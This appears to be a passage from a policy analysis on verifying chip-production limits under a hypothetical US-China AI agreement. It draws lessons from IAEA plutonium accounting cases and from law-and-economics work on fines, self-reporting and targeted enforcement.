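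The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. The deadline is a month for a sudden diversion and a year for a gradual one. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated whether inspectors could do this at Rokkasho, a plant then planned for northern Japan that would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains the calculation. Miller assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one balance a year. With a 5% false alarm probability and a 95% detection probability, the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 standard deviations:

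3.29 × 1% × about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year = about 246 kg

That is enough for more than 30 weapons. An operator who diverted 8 kg over the year would trigger an alarm only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator would.

More frequent balances help if the diversion is quick. Hakkila and colleagues calculated detection probabilities for the separation area of a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, with a 5% false alarm probability for each balance. Inspectors would have a 97% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg if it happened within a seven-day balance period, 82% within a 30-day period and 20% within a 360-day period. These figures assume the inspectors have sound data and can measure as accurately as the operator. A full physical inventory takes about a week, according to Lyman, so weekly balances have to rely on estimates of the plutonium still moving through the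 pipes and tanks.

### How three discrepancies ended

The cases below show how long it can take to explain an alarm. In 1988, a plant at Tokai, Japan, began making reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Powder stuck to the equipment inside its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant's unexplained difference had grown to about 69 kg. The operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), had an instrument to measure the stuck powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg. The measurements therefore could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon.

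Lyman reports that the IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes and measure the powder directly, but PNC resisted. The dispute became public in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, disclosed the discrepancy. The institute asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. The campaign newsletter WISE reports that Japanese officials insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue in April.

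PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced the glove boxes at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the difference was below 10 kg. This account of the settlement, which comes from Lyman, a critic of the IAEA, suggests that most of the missing plutonium never left the building. The remaining difference could still have exceeded 8 kg.

The case also drew a complaint of unequal treatment. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994) reproduces a North Korean statement accusing the agency of "double standards" for defending Japan while making an issue of North Korea's much smaller amount of plutonium. North Korea had an obvious interest in making this accusation, and it left the IAEA that month. But a US-China agreement would face similar complaints if inspectors readily accepted one country's explanations and kept questioning the other's.

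At the Tokai reprocessing plant, a separate facility, much of the discrepancy came from waste that the operator had measured badly. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had produced 6.9 tonnes in that time, so the shortfall was about 3%. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium. According to Dawn, it first said that 94 kg of the shortfall was in waste water.

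By April the government had revised the unexplained part to 59 kg and, in The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), blamed a calculation error. Lyman gives the rest of the breakdown:

| Explanation for the 206 kg | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Left in liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into another element, americium | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal casings of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

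Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. But the IAEA had some independent evidence. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the tanks of liquid waste. In 1998 the agency told Japan that its results differed from the operator's figures. It expected the corrected amounts to match its own data and remained confident that nobody had diverted plutonium. The samples make the explanation for the liquid waste more credible, but 59 kg is still more than seven times the IAEA's detection goal. The public learned of the problem about five years after the agency reported its results to Japan.

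The expected amount was unreliable too, because it depended on reactor operators' calculations of how much plutonium their spent fuel contained. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of the plant's records found a different bias for each type of reactor. The IAEA now compares the fuel manufacturer's data with measurements at the reprocessing plant, instead of using the reactor calculations. Japan also began to publish more detail, and its government's figures for 2004 were the first to include a chart of changes in the plutonium stock, according to Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*.

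At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the loss was real. A pipe feeding the tank where the operator measured incoming fuel solution cracked from metal fatigue. The operator's report, quoted in The Independent (2005), found that the pipe might have started to fail in August 2004 and that large amounts were leaking by January 2005. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a sealed cell by the time the operator found the leak on 20 April. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman gives 190 kg. Both figures are at least 20 times the IAEA's goal.

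The plant's accounting eventually exposed the leak. Lyman reports that the safeguards department noticed an unusual difference in the accounts in March, and a camera inspection found the liquid about a month later. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) says that the operators' failure to monitor process indicators made the leak worse. Modern Power Systems reports that the operator's own inquiry blamed a "new plant" culture in which nobody expected leaks. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the British regulator set out 55 recommendations and actions and prosecuted the operator, which a court fined £500,000.

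No plutonium left the site, but Thorp's record weakens the claim that frequent accounting will quickly catch a diversion. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said the accounting system was not meant to track material so quickly. Euratom also had access to the plant's data, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner.

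### The dispute over seals and cameras

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, makes two main criticisms of the IAEA based on these cases. It has been reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, so they can last for years. In practice, it also replaced its 8 kg goal with whatever loss existing measurements could detect. The IAEA later dropped that weaker standard, which some saw as tightening the rules, but Lyman suspects this only hid how little accounting could detect. In 2001 the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was still 1%, the figure Miller had used in 1990.

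Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, much as airline passengers accept stricter security checks. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators may ignore frequent alarms or even switch off the equipment. Accepting more false alarms therefore helps only if someone can investigate each one quickly.

Ehinger and Johnson, who describe how the IAEA set up inspections at Rokkasho, concede Miller's main point. They write that experts always knew accounting could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kg at a plant of that size. The IAEA therefore added other checks. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Instruments track the liquid through the tanks, and inspectors check the plutonium in process about every ten days instead of monthly. Inspectors can also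 visit and take samples at short notice.

An operator would have to defeat several of these checks at once to get away with a diversion, and surveillance can detect a theft too small to show up in the accounts. However, the checks' combined protection is hard to estimate. Hakkila and colleagues estimated that sensors at the openings of a plutonium storage area would detect the removal of 8 kg over ten days more than 95% of the time, but would detect the same removal over a year only 19% of the time. In the area that receives and cuts up spent fuel, the figure stayed above 95% in both cases. These estimates assumed that equipment still in development would work as planned, and the researchers knew of no sound method for combining the checks into one probability.

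Kuperman and colleagues reply that cameras and seals are "no substitute" for better accounting, because they can't cover all of a plant's pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. Lyman adds that the approach at Rokkasho relied on full cooperation from Japan and the operator, so it might fail where inspectors need it most. Ehinger and Johnson also found that reviewing camera footage took a lot of time and that proving nobody had tampered with shared equipment was expensive. They recommend that inspectors, operators and governments each have their own instruments where possible. Inspectors at a chip fab would have the same reason to bring their own test equipment.

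### Counting dies instead of measuring liquid

Accounting at a chip fab should be easier than the nuclear record suggests. Plutonium sticks to equipment, decays and dissolves into waste, so even an honestly run plant will have an unexplained difference between its records and its measured stock. Dies do none of these things, so an honestly run fab's accounts should balance apart from occasional mistakes.

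Plutonium plants and chip fabs differ most in how accurately they can measure scrap. Tokai had 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, and the measurement error for the impure material was 10–50%. Even a 10% error on 150 kg is 15 kg, almost twice the amount the IAEA aims to detect. A failed die counts as one die however badly it failed, so scrap could be among the most reliable parts of a fab's account if the fab has to hand it over.

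Inspectors would also have an easier target at the hypothetical fab. The 8 kg goal is about 0.1% of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium. The same share of the fab's quarterly output would be about 270 chips, far fewer than the overrun of 2,500. Because the inspectors' estimate has 1% uncertainty, an overrun of either size would be hard to detect from statistics alone, but a physical count could detect both.

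Some problems would be worse at a chip fab. Exit detectors can pick up radiation from plutonium, but a die in a worker's pocket emits none. The material balance also covers only wafers that inspectors know about. If the fab runs an undeclared lot, every recorded die can be accounted for while the extra chips leave the building. Inspectors would need their own count of wafers entering the line and would have to check that no other line was running.

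### Who must prove what, and by when

Inspectors should have to show that the discrepancy is larger than their measurement error would normally produce. That should be enough to require the fab to open its scrap store and records, but not to find it guilty. If the inspectors overestimated the fab's yield by 6,000 chips, those chips were never made, and an honest fab can't hand them over.

The burden of proof should move to the fab if the physical count shows that dies are missing, because the fab controlled them and has the best evidence of where they went. If it can't explain the loss by the deadline, the agreement could count the missing dies as accelerators made, without inspectors having to prove that someone stole or sold them. The same rule should apply to a fab that refuses access. Otherwise, an operator could do what PNC did and leave the evidence inside its own equipment.

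The deadlines can be short because most of the evidence is in one place. Inspectors could seal the scrap and records within a day of the alarm and finish the recount and retests in two weeks. The fab could have a month in total to explain any missing dies. The investigation should start without waiting for a manager to decide whether the alarm matters, because at Thorp about a month passed between the accounting anomaly and the camera inspection.

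A one-month deadline would limit how many more chips the fab could hide during the dispute. The fuel plant at Tokai took 30 months after the public disclosure to reduce its discrepancy below 10 kg. In that time, a fab hiding 2,500 chips a quarter would collect 25,000. In France, Euratom found an unacceptable discrepancy at a plutonium plant in Cadarache in 2002 and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. The deadline would not stop a government from using chips it already had, and 2,500 of them could pass the MIRI draft's prohibited training threshold in 4.7 days.

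Some investigations will need more time, for example if inspectors have to trace a shipment to another country. The fab could then seal the disputed number of chips from its current production until the inspectors finish. A dishonest fab would gain nothing by delaying, and the chips would be returned if the fab turned out to be honest. Sealing 6,000 chips would tie up about $186 million at the price implied by the MIRI draft, so the inspectors should also face a final deadline.

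Governments should not be able to vote on the physical count, because the United States or China could then use its veto in the MIRI draft's Executive Council to block a finding against its own fab. The technical body could report the count and the fab's explanation to all members, following the same procedure and deadlines in every country. The council would decide only how to respond.

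## Penalties for small deviations

Once the technical body has reported that a fab's account is wrong, the Executive Council has to decide how large the penalty should be. If the penalty is too small, a fab can profit from hiding chips. If it is large and the evidence is doubtful, it will sometimes punish honest fabs. Economists who study law enforcement have worked on both problems since the 1960s.

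### Fines when inspectors make mistakes

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* that people weigh a punishment by how likely they are to receive it. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) conclude in their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the fine should therefore equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. An offence that does $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of detection calls for a fine of $1,000. If the aim is only to make the offence unprofitable, the fine is based on the offender's gain instead of the harm.

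If each hidden chip is worth $30,000 to the hypothetical fab, close to the price in the MIRI draft, hiding 2,500 chips gains it $75 million. With a limit of 1.645 standard deviations, inspectors flag such an overrun 26% of the time, so Becker's rule gives a fine of about $289 million.

That fine is too small, because honest fabs would sometimes pay it too. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. When inspectors miss a cheat, cheating costs less. When they punish an honest fab, obeying the rule costs more, so the fab has less to lose by breaking it. They credit this second point to Ivan Png, who made it in 1986, and had written about legal error themselves in 1989. What deters a fab is the difference between the two probabilities:

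smallest deterrent fine = gain from cheating / (detection probability − false alarm probability)

At this limit, inspectors would flag a dishonest fab in 26% of quarters and an honest one in 5%. Given that difference of 21 percentage points, the fine has to exceed $358 million to deter cheating. An honest fab would pay it in one quarter out of 20, or $18 million a quarter on average. If inspectors flagged honest and dishonest fabs equally often, no fine would deter cheating.

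| Limit in standard deviations | Honest fabs flagged | Fabs hiding 2,500 chips flagged | Smallest deterrent fine | Average cost to an honest fab per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | $220 million | $35 million |
| 1.645 | 5% | 26% | $358 million | $18 million |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | $0.9 billion | $9 million |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | $3.5 billion | $4.7 million |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | $57 billion | $1.8 million |

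Better measurement reduces both the fine and its cost to honest fabs. With a standard deviation of 760 chips and a limit of 1,250, inspectors would flag 95% of fabs hiding 2,500 chips and 5% of honest ones. A fine of $83 million would be enough, and would cost an honest fab about $4 million a quarter on average. The fine would be about one-fortieth as large as under the limit of three standard deviations, and its cost to an honest fab would be slightly lower.

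### Rare and severe penalties

The table seems to favour the highest limit and the largest fine. The economist James Mirrlees reached a general version of this result in the 1970s, when he studied how an employer can motivate a worker whose effort it can't see. If results are normally distributed around the worker's effort, the employer can punish only the very worst results, but extremely harshly. The worker then has a strong reason to make an effort, and a diligent worker is almost never punished.

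The result depends on how quickly the tail of a normal distribution falls off. A fab hiding 2,500 chips is about five times as likely as an honest one to exceed a limit of 1.645 standard deviations, 17 times as likely to exceed three and 43 times as likely to exceed four. If the fine is the smallest that deters cheating, an honest fab's expected cost is the gain from cheating divided by one less than this ratio, so it shrinks towards zero as the limit rises.

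Limits on fines prevent an agreement from going far in this direction. At five standard deviations, an honest fab would pay less than $0.7 million a quarter on average, but the fine would be $2.4 trillion. Even the $57 billion fine at four standard deviations is nearly two years of the hypothetical fab's revenue at $30,000 a chip. A company can't pay more than it owns, and *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) describes companies that deliberately lower this limit by moving their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. There are also political limits. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington's warning that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair".

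Inspectors may also underestimate how often large measurement errors occur. Suppose that in one quarter out of 100 a fault in their method triples the standard deviation to 7,500 chips. They would hardly notice this in their records. But the chance of an honest fab exceeding a limit of four of the usual standard deviations would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 1,060. Under the $57 billion fine, its average cost would rise from $1.8 million to $54 million a quarter. With a limit of three standard deviations, the cost would only about double. Inspectors would need thousands of quarters of data to measure a probability as small as 1 in 32,000, so the evidence is weakest for the limits that look best in these calculations.

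Polinsky and Shavell add that a fine should usually be lower if the people who might pay it dislike risk. Most people at risk of a mistaken fine are innocent, because law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders. A fab that faced even a remote chance of bankruptcy might refuse to take part, or ask its government to stay out of the agreement.

### Why an honest fab may aim too low

Large fines can also change what honest fabs do. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, studied firms that don't know exactly where a court will set the legal limit. Such a firm may escape punishment, which encourages it to go too far, but being more careful also reduces its chance of paying anything, which encourages it to be too cautious. The firm can end up too cautious even when the court is as likely to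 err in one direction as the other. Random error in measuring the firm's conduct affects it in the same way as uncertainty about the limit.

Suppose the agreement fined the hypothetical fab $1 billion for any output above 250,000 chips, even if the fab declared the excess. The fab's output varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 7,500 chips. The fab would lower its target to about 8,000 chips below the quota, the point where giving up one more chip would lose as much in sales as it saved in expected fines. It would give up about $240 million in sales a quarter, and would still pay the fine in 14% of quarters because of unexpectedly good yield.

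The same fine would also fail to restrain a fab that had decided to break the rule. Since the fine doesn't grow with the overrun, a fab with spare capacity would do better to aim more than about 20,500 chips above its quota and pay $1 billion nearly every time. Heyes explains that the size of a penalty affects whether a firm breaks a rule, but the extent of the breach depends only on how fast the penalty grows.

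Calfee and Craswell suggest either changing the penalty or moving the official limit. A tolerance band moves the limit, but a producer with steady output can use the band as extra quota. Changing the penalty avoids that problem if the fine for exceeding the quota by one chip is small.

Uncertainty costs firms more when larger deviations are more likely to bring enforcement, according to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). When inspectors test a fab's estimated output against its quota, larger overruns are more likely to bring enforcement, so an honest fab would have a financial reason to help them measure more accurately, while a fab that hides chips would want the estimates to stay imprecise.

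### Fixed fines, rising scales and charges per chip

The fine of $358 million is just enough to remove the profit from hiding 2,500 chips, but smaller overruns remain profitable. If the fab hid 1,300 chips, its chance of a flag would rise from 5% to only 13%, and it would gain about $10 million a quarter on average after fines. It would also profit from hiding more than about 11,300 chips. Inspectors would flag it almost every time, but an honest fab already pays an average of $18 million a quarter in fines, so cheating would add only about $340 million in expected fines, less than the chips would be worth.

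Calfee and Craswell show how to correct a fixed fine so that the first hidden chip doesn't pay:

fixed fine = harm from one more unit / increase in the probability of punishment from one more unit

If the fine is based on a value of $30,000 a chip instead of the harm, it comes to $727 million, because the first hidden chip raises the probability of a flag by only 0.0041 percentage points. This fine would deter overruns of up to about 23,000 chips, but an honest fab would pay $36 million a quarter on average. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) again found that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment is generally the wrong rule under some kinds of penalty.

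Under a rising scale, the fab pays a fixed rate for each chip by which the estimate exceeds the limit. The limit is 4,100 chips above the declaration, and a fab with no hidden chips exceeds it in 5% of quarters, so the rate has to be 20 times the gain from hiding a chip, or $600,000. This deters overruns of every size, because a fab that hides more chips exceeds the limit more often. An honest fab pays about $31 million a quarter on average. A fab that narrowly exceeds the limit pays little, which reduces disputes over marginal cases, but an estimate of 256,000 chips against a declaration of 250,000 would still cost the fab $1.1 billion.

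The agreement could drop the limit and charge for any positive gap between estimate and declaration. The estimate for an honest fab would be too high half the time, so the rate would have to be $60,000 a chip. The fab would pay an average of about $60 million a quarter, because it would be charged when the estimate was too high but receive nothing when it was too low.

Calfee and Craswell's last rule removes this imbalance. Defendants on the wrong side of the line pay for the excess, and those on the right side receive a matching payment. For the fab, the charge would be

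charge = $30,000 × (estimated output − declared output)

and a negative result would be a credit. A fab that hides 2,500 chips would pay $75 million on average, exactly what the chips are worth, so a slightly higher rate would make cheating a loss. An honest fab's charges and credits would average zero.

| Penalty | Overruns it deters | Average cost to an honest fab per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $358 million above the 4,100-chip limit | 2,500 to 11,300 chips | $18 million |
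| Fixed fine of $727 million above the same limit | Up to 23,000 chips | $36 million |
| $600,000 for each chip above the same limit | All | $31 million |
| $60,000 for each chip above the declaration | All | $60 million |
| Charge of just over $30,000 a chip, with matching credits | All | None |

A charge with credits adds the same amount to a fab's average bill for every hidden chip, from the first to the ten thousandth, and nobody has to decide whether the fab is guilty. Under a test with a limit, a fab that hid only a few chips would risk very little more than an honest one. Calfee and Craswell thought the only drawback of a charge with credits was that every defendant would have to come to court, including those owed money. That matters much less for chip plants, because inspectors would visit each of them every quarter anyway.

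The payments would be large, with a standard deviation of $75 million a quarter, but they would go in both directions and partly cancel out over time. If the errors were independent, the five-year total would have a standard deviation of about $335 million, or 0.2% of the fab's sales. The earlier proposal to adjust the next quota by the gap works the same way, with chips instead of money.

### When a price is the wrong tool

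Credits give every fab a reason to make inspectors underestimate its output. If a fab could lower the estimate by 1,250 chips, or 0.5%, it would receive $37.5 million a quarter if it hid no chips, and pay nothing if it hid 1,250. Heyes reviews models of firms that spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by setting up clean areas in a plant for inspectors to find. In these models, more frequent inspections or heavier penalties can make matters worse by encouraging such spending, whereas more thorough inspections encourage firms to become easier to check. An honest fab would also lose $150 million a year if the inspectors' own bias made their estimates consistently 0.5% too high.

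The charge is also unsuitable if the cap is a security limit. In the model that Polinsky and Shavell describe, a fine equal to the harm lets people go ahead when their gain exceeds the harm, and society accepts the result. This may be sensible for some kinds of pollution. But under a charge of $30,000 a chip, a government could buy 20,000 unmonitored chips for $600 million, and the agreement is meant to prevent that purchase however much the government would pay. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to the offender's gain, it will want much stronger, possibly complete, deterrence.

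The parties could raise the rate to $300,000 a chip. A hidden chip would then cost the fab ten times its market value on average. But the honest fab's payments would have a standard deviation of $750 million a quarter, and the reward for biasing the estimate would also be ten times larger. The charge therefore works best where measurement is accurate and the chips stay under supervision, as when a fab openly declares an excess.

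### Separate rules for excess and false records

An honest excess and a false record need different treatment, because a fab may declare too many chips after an unexpectedly good yield, but recording thousands of working dies as failures is deliberate. American environmental law makes a similar distinction. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy, under which a company that finds its own violation can avoid all punitive penalties if it meets nine conditions. The conditions include reporting the violation within 21 days and before any inspection has been announced, generally correcting it within 60 days, and having had no identical or closely related violation at that plant in the past three years.

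The company still has to pay back whatever it gained from the violation. Otherwise, it could break the rule on purpose, report itself and keep the profit. For a declared excess of 3,000 chips, the hypothetical fab would pay $90 million or give up 3,000 chips from its next quota, with no further penalty.

Declaring an excess also has to cost less than hiding it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting the fine for a self-reported violation just below the average fine the violator would expect if it didn't report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991) is an early formal treatment of such schemes. According to Heyes, their two advantages are that inspectors don't have to search for violations that firms report, and that firms face a known cost instead of an uncertain one.

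The penalty for false records can be based on much stronger evidence than the estimate. Suppose an alarm triggers only a recount of the scrap, not a fine, and the recount exposes nine in ten fabs that hid chips there, as assumed earlier. A fab that hides 2,500 chips then has a 23% chance of exposure (0.26 × 0.9), and a fine of $321 million is enough to deter it. An honest fab would face the recount in 5% of quarters but almost never the fine, because its scrapped dies would still be there. This works better than any fixed fine based on the estimate alone. Hiding 3,000 chips would cost an average of $95 million in fines, slightly more than the $90 million charge for declaring them. If inspectors counted the scrap every quarter, the fine could fall to $83 million.

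Penalizing false scrap records also means that inspectors don't have to find the chips. Polinsky and Shavell compare fines for a dangerous act with fines for the damage that follows. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of a leak that would cause $10 million in damage, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a leak, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. Fines for false scrap records work the same way, because inspectors can establish within weeks that dies are missing, even though only some of them may ever turn up in a secret data centre.

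The penalties for false records would still need to vary with the severity of the offence. Plant inspectors will find late reports and mislabelled lots as well as missing dies. If each carried the maximum fine, a manager who had already mislabelled a lot would face no larger fine for also hiding chips. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when the same inspection can reveal many kinds of offence, only the most harmful should carry the maximum.

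The Audit Policy's record is a reason for some caution about leniency. In 2005, about 1,500 of the 1.1 million facilities regulated by the EPA disclosed violations, and an analysis of the policy's early years found that most disclosures concerned reporting and record-keeping. An earlier study by Stafford found that the policy had no significant effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. Other researchers have speculated that some companies report small violations to cover up larger ones. In Stafford's model, rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can raise compliance, but it can also lead firms to disclose instead of complying. A fab might declare 500 extra chips to look trustworthy while writing off 2,500 more as scrap. An honest declaration should therefore reduce the penalty for the declared chips but not the number of scrap counts.

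Heyes gives another reason to make the legal route cheap. Higher fines encourage firms to spend more on contesting fines as well as on obeying the rule. In one model of illegal dumping, a larger fine could therefore lead to more dumping, whereas cheaper legal disposal always reduced it. Similarly, a fab with 6,000 surplus dies has little reason to hide them if sealing them for the next quarter costs almost nothing, even if the fine is only moderate.

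Fines also have to reach whoever made the decision. When an employee causes harm, Polinsky and Shavell would generally have the employer pay, because it has more money and can control its staff. They see a case for prison when employees have too little money for the threat of a fine or dismissal to deter them. If a manager sold chips on the side, the company could be fined and the manager imprisoned. But if a government ordered the overrun at a fab it owned and also collected the fine, it would be paying itself. The penalty would have to impose a real loss on that government, such as a reduced quota or the temporary sealing of chips at its other fabs.

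### Closer inspection after repeated flags

If fines are capped, inspectors can still penalise a suspicious fab by watching it more closely. Shimshack and Ward (2018) report that American agencies for fisheries, workplace safety, food and drugs, energy and securities all routinely treat frequent violators more harshly. Harrington explained in 1988 how this can work when fines are low. In his model, as Stafford describes it, inspectors divide firms into a good group and a target group, which they visit more often. They move any firm they find in violation into the target group, and a firm that passes an inspection there has some chance of returning to the good group.

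Suppose politics limits the fine to $200 million. In the ordinary group, where the inspector's standard deviation is 2,500 chips, hiding 2,500 chips would add $42 million to the hypothetical fab's expected fines, so the fab would hide them. Under closer inspection, with a standard deviation of 760 chips, hiding them would add $180 million, so the fab would stop. It would cheat for about four quarters before its first flag, then comply for as long as close inspection lasted. Overall, it would cheat in about 50% of quarters if close inspection lasted one year, and in about 25% if it lasted three.

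Close inspection limits shaving but doesn't end it. To deter the fab from cheating in the ordinary group, a flag would have to cost it $358 million in total, whether in fines, delays or lost quota. An honest fab would still bear $18 million a quarter. Escalation can replace part of a fine that is politically impossible, but it doesn't improve the evidence behind the flag.

Acting only on repeated flags protects honest fabs better than acting on a single flag. Over eight quarters, an honest fab has a 34% chance of at least one flag but only a 6% chance of two or more. For a fab hiding 2,500 chips a quarter, the chance of two or more is 66%. Testing the eight-quarter total would catch 88% of such fabs with about the same number of false alarms. Counting flags is easier to explain to a government, but it treats an estimate just over the limit the same as one far beyond it.

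Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proposes moving firms into the target group at random and releasing them only when an inspection shows that they comply. Her scheme requires fewer inspections than Harrington's. It would also have a diplomatic advantage under a chip agreement, because a government whose fab was selected at random couldn't complain of being accused.

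Evidence for Harrington's model is mixed. Stafford cites a study of American pulp and paper mills whose results were broadly consistent with targeted enforcement. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results may not hold without his assumptions that all firms are identical and their compliance costs are known. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory test in which participants changed their behaviour less sharply between the groups than the model predicts, and attributes this to limited rationality. An agreement therefore shouldn't assume that a fab will stop cheating as soon as inspectors move it to the target group.

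Shimshack and Ward add that maintaining the same threat against frequent violators costs a regulator more. At the hypothetical fab, close inspection would mean retesting about 44% of the wafers instead of 8%. An inspectorate covering 20 plants could probably do this at two or three at once but would struggle at ten.

### Retaliation between states that can't be sure

No court can make the United States or China pay a fine that its government refuses to pay. Ultimately, each government is deterred by what the other would do in response, and each would be responding to uncertain evidence.

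Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984, for cartels whose members see the market price but not one another's output. When the price drops, a member may have secretly exceeded its output limit, or demand may have been weak. In their model, any price below an agreed trigger starts a price war of fixed length, after which the members return to their limits. This threat keeps every member from cheating, but weak demand still starts price wars from time to time. The members have to go through with them even though they know that nobody cheated, because otherwise the threat would no longer deter cheating.

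*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), by the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, examines arms races in which states see each other's behaviour imperfectly. Countries in a chip agreement would have the same difficulty. Suppose each country has one fab like the hypothetical one, and an alarm at either fab suspends cooperation for a fixed time, costing each side $100 million a quarter. Hiding 2,500 chips once gains a country $75 million and raises the chance of a suspension that quarter from 10% to 30%. If neither side discounts the future, a suspension has to last at least six quarters to make cheating unprofitable.

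Two honest countries would trigger a false alarm about every ten quarters. If each alarm led to a six-quarter suspension, they would spend 37% of the time punishing each other although neither had cheated. With the more accurate check, which has a standard deviation of 760 chips, a one-quarter suspension would be enough, and they would spend about 9% of the time under suspension. That share could be lower still if countries inspected the scrap store before retaliating.

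Cartel members all see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun and when it will end. Two governments that rely on their own intelligence may reach different estimates. If China cut its cooperation because of an estimate that the United States had never seen, the United States could mistake the cut for a breach and retaliate. The technical body could prevent this by giving both governments the same estimate on the same day, with the length of any suspension fixed in advance.

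Responding to a rival's extra chips by making more chips would add to the stockpile that the agreement is meant to limit, and inspectors would find it hard to distinguish from cheating. Suspending chip sales or sealing part of the rival's new production would hurt the rival without adding computing power, and both measures are easy to reverse if the alarm turns out to be false.
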